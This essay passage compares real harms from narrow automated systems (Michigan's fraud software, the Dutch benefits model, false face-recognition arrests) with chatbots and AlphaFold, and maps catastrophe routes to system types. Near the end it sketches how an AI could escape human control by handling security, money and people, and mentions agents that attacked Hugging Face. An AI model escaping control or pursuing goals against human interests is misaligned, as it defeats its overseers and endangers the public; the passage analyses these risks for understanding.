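Software that accuses people of welfare fraud is also narrow, but it has a much worse record than AlphaFold. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan decided 40,195 cases of suspected unemployment fraud without human involvement. When the state reviewed these decisions, it found that 85% were wrong, so the system had falsely accused about 34,000 people. The state demanded penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. In another 22,589 cases, an official had played some part, and the error rate was lower but still 44%.

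In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. The model counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores without knowing why they had scored high. The authority wrongly treated at least 26,000 parents as fraudsters, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

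The model was only one cause of the Dutch scandal. The law was so strict that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake, and officials had targeted some groups without using the model. The Michigan software caused harm much more directly because it made the decisions. Its method was also far simpler than those of modern AI systems, so a program does not have to be large or even use machine learning to be harmful.

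Face recognition has caused fewer known harms, but each can be traced to the system just as clearly. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a program wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match.

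An accurate program can produce such errors when it searches a large database. Suppose it mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. If police search ten million photographs for a culprit who isn't among them, they can expect about ten false matches. Whether one of those people goes to jail depends on what the police do next, such as checking where the person was at the time of the crime.

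AlphaFold is safer than these systems mainly because scientists use its predictions as hypotheses to test. The state of Michigan used its system's output as a reason to take people's money, and the accused had to prove the output wrong.

### A billion users and three million

Chatbots have more than a billion users, and about three million researchers have used AlphaFold. If both were equally dangerous per user, we would expect chatbots to have more than 300 times as many victims. Chatbot companies have faced dozens of lawsuits and there have been none over AlphaFold, but that doesn't prove chatbots are riskier per user.

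Even a perfect record would leave room for doubt. When none of *n* people has suffered a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For AlphaFold this is

3 ÷ 3,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

A harm that affects one in a million users would have 1,000 victims among a billion chatbot users. AlphaFold has too few users to reveal a danger as rare as the ones people worry about with chatbots. This doesn't suggest that AlphaFold is hurting people, and there are good reasons to think it is very safe.

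The ranking of systems can also depend on whether it uses total harm, harm per user or the worst possible harm. This table uses invented numbers to compare a chatbot that can only talk, and whose filters block help with weapons, with a tool that designs new proteins.

| | Chatbot | Protein-design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 3 million |
| Serious harms per user each year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
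| Serious harms each year | 1,000 | 30 |
| Worst single event | A few deaths | A pandemic that kills 10 million |

The chatbot does over 30 times as much harm in an ordinary year, but the design tool is ten times as dangerous per user and has a far worse worst case. How much the pandemic changes this comparison depends on its probability. At 1 in 1,000,000 a year, it adds 10 expected deaths, and the chatbot still does more harm. At 1 in 10,000, it adds 1,000, and the design tool becomes slightly worse overall. We can't tell from existing data which probability is closer to the truth.

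The right measure of harm depends on the decision. A health ministry that wants to reduce deaths next year should look at total harm, and someone choosing a product for their child should look at harm per user. A regulator deciding whether to let a company publish a model's weights has to consider the worst case, because it can't reverse the decision.

Counting users also leaves out people whom a system affects but who don't use it. Michigan's fraud software had few official users and tens of thousands of victims who had never agreed to use it. Scams and fake nude pictures made with general-purpose AI hurt people who may never have opened a chatbot.

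### Which catastrophes depend on which systems

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* separates two routes to extinction. In one, people misuse AI or cause an accident, which can happen with language models and biological design tools that exist today. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests. This scenario usually assumes the system has abilities about as broad as a person's. Some other catastrophes don't fit neatly into either category.

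| Catastrophe | Role of general-purpose models | Role of specialised systems |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control over AI | Probably essential | Tools that an AI agent could use |
| Engineered pandemic | Explain and plan the work | Design or assess biological material |
| Cyberattack on power or water supplies | Find flaws and act on them | Usually minor |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Could give leaders bad advice | Could misread signals as an attack |
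| Permanent dictatorship | Propaganda, and doing the work of officials | Identify and track opponents |

Loss of control depends most clearly on general-purpose models. To escape human control and stay outside it, a system would have to deal with security, money and people, often in situations its developers never trained it for. AlphaFold can't do any of this, however accurate it becomes, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do some of it.

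Both kinds of system contribute to the danger of an engineered pandemic. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that language models could allow more people to cause harm, while biological design tools could increase the harm that a skilled person can do. If so, a ban on powerful chatbots or controls on design tools would each address only one of these risks.

The risk that a narrow system could cause a nuclear war predates modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A specialised AI system could make the same kind of mistake without having goals of its own, and officers who have seen it perform well for years may be less willing to doubt it.

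Narrow systems could also help cause an existential catastrophe in which nobody dies suddenly. A government with facial recognition on every street could find its opponents before they organise, and might stay in power for a very long time. The government wouldn't need superintelligence to do this, although general-purpose models could replace many of the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to obey.

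The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to separate, because general-purpose agents can now operate specialised tools, as they did with protein software in the Virtual Lab project. A malicious user would want the same combination, and safety tests that examine the agent and the software separately could miss what they can do together.
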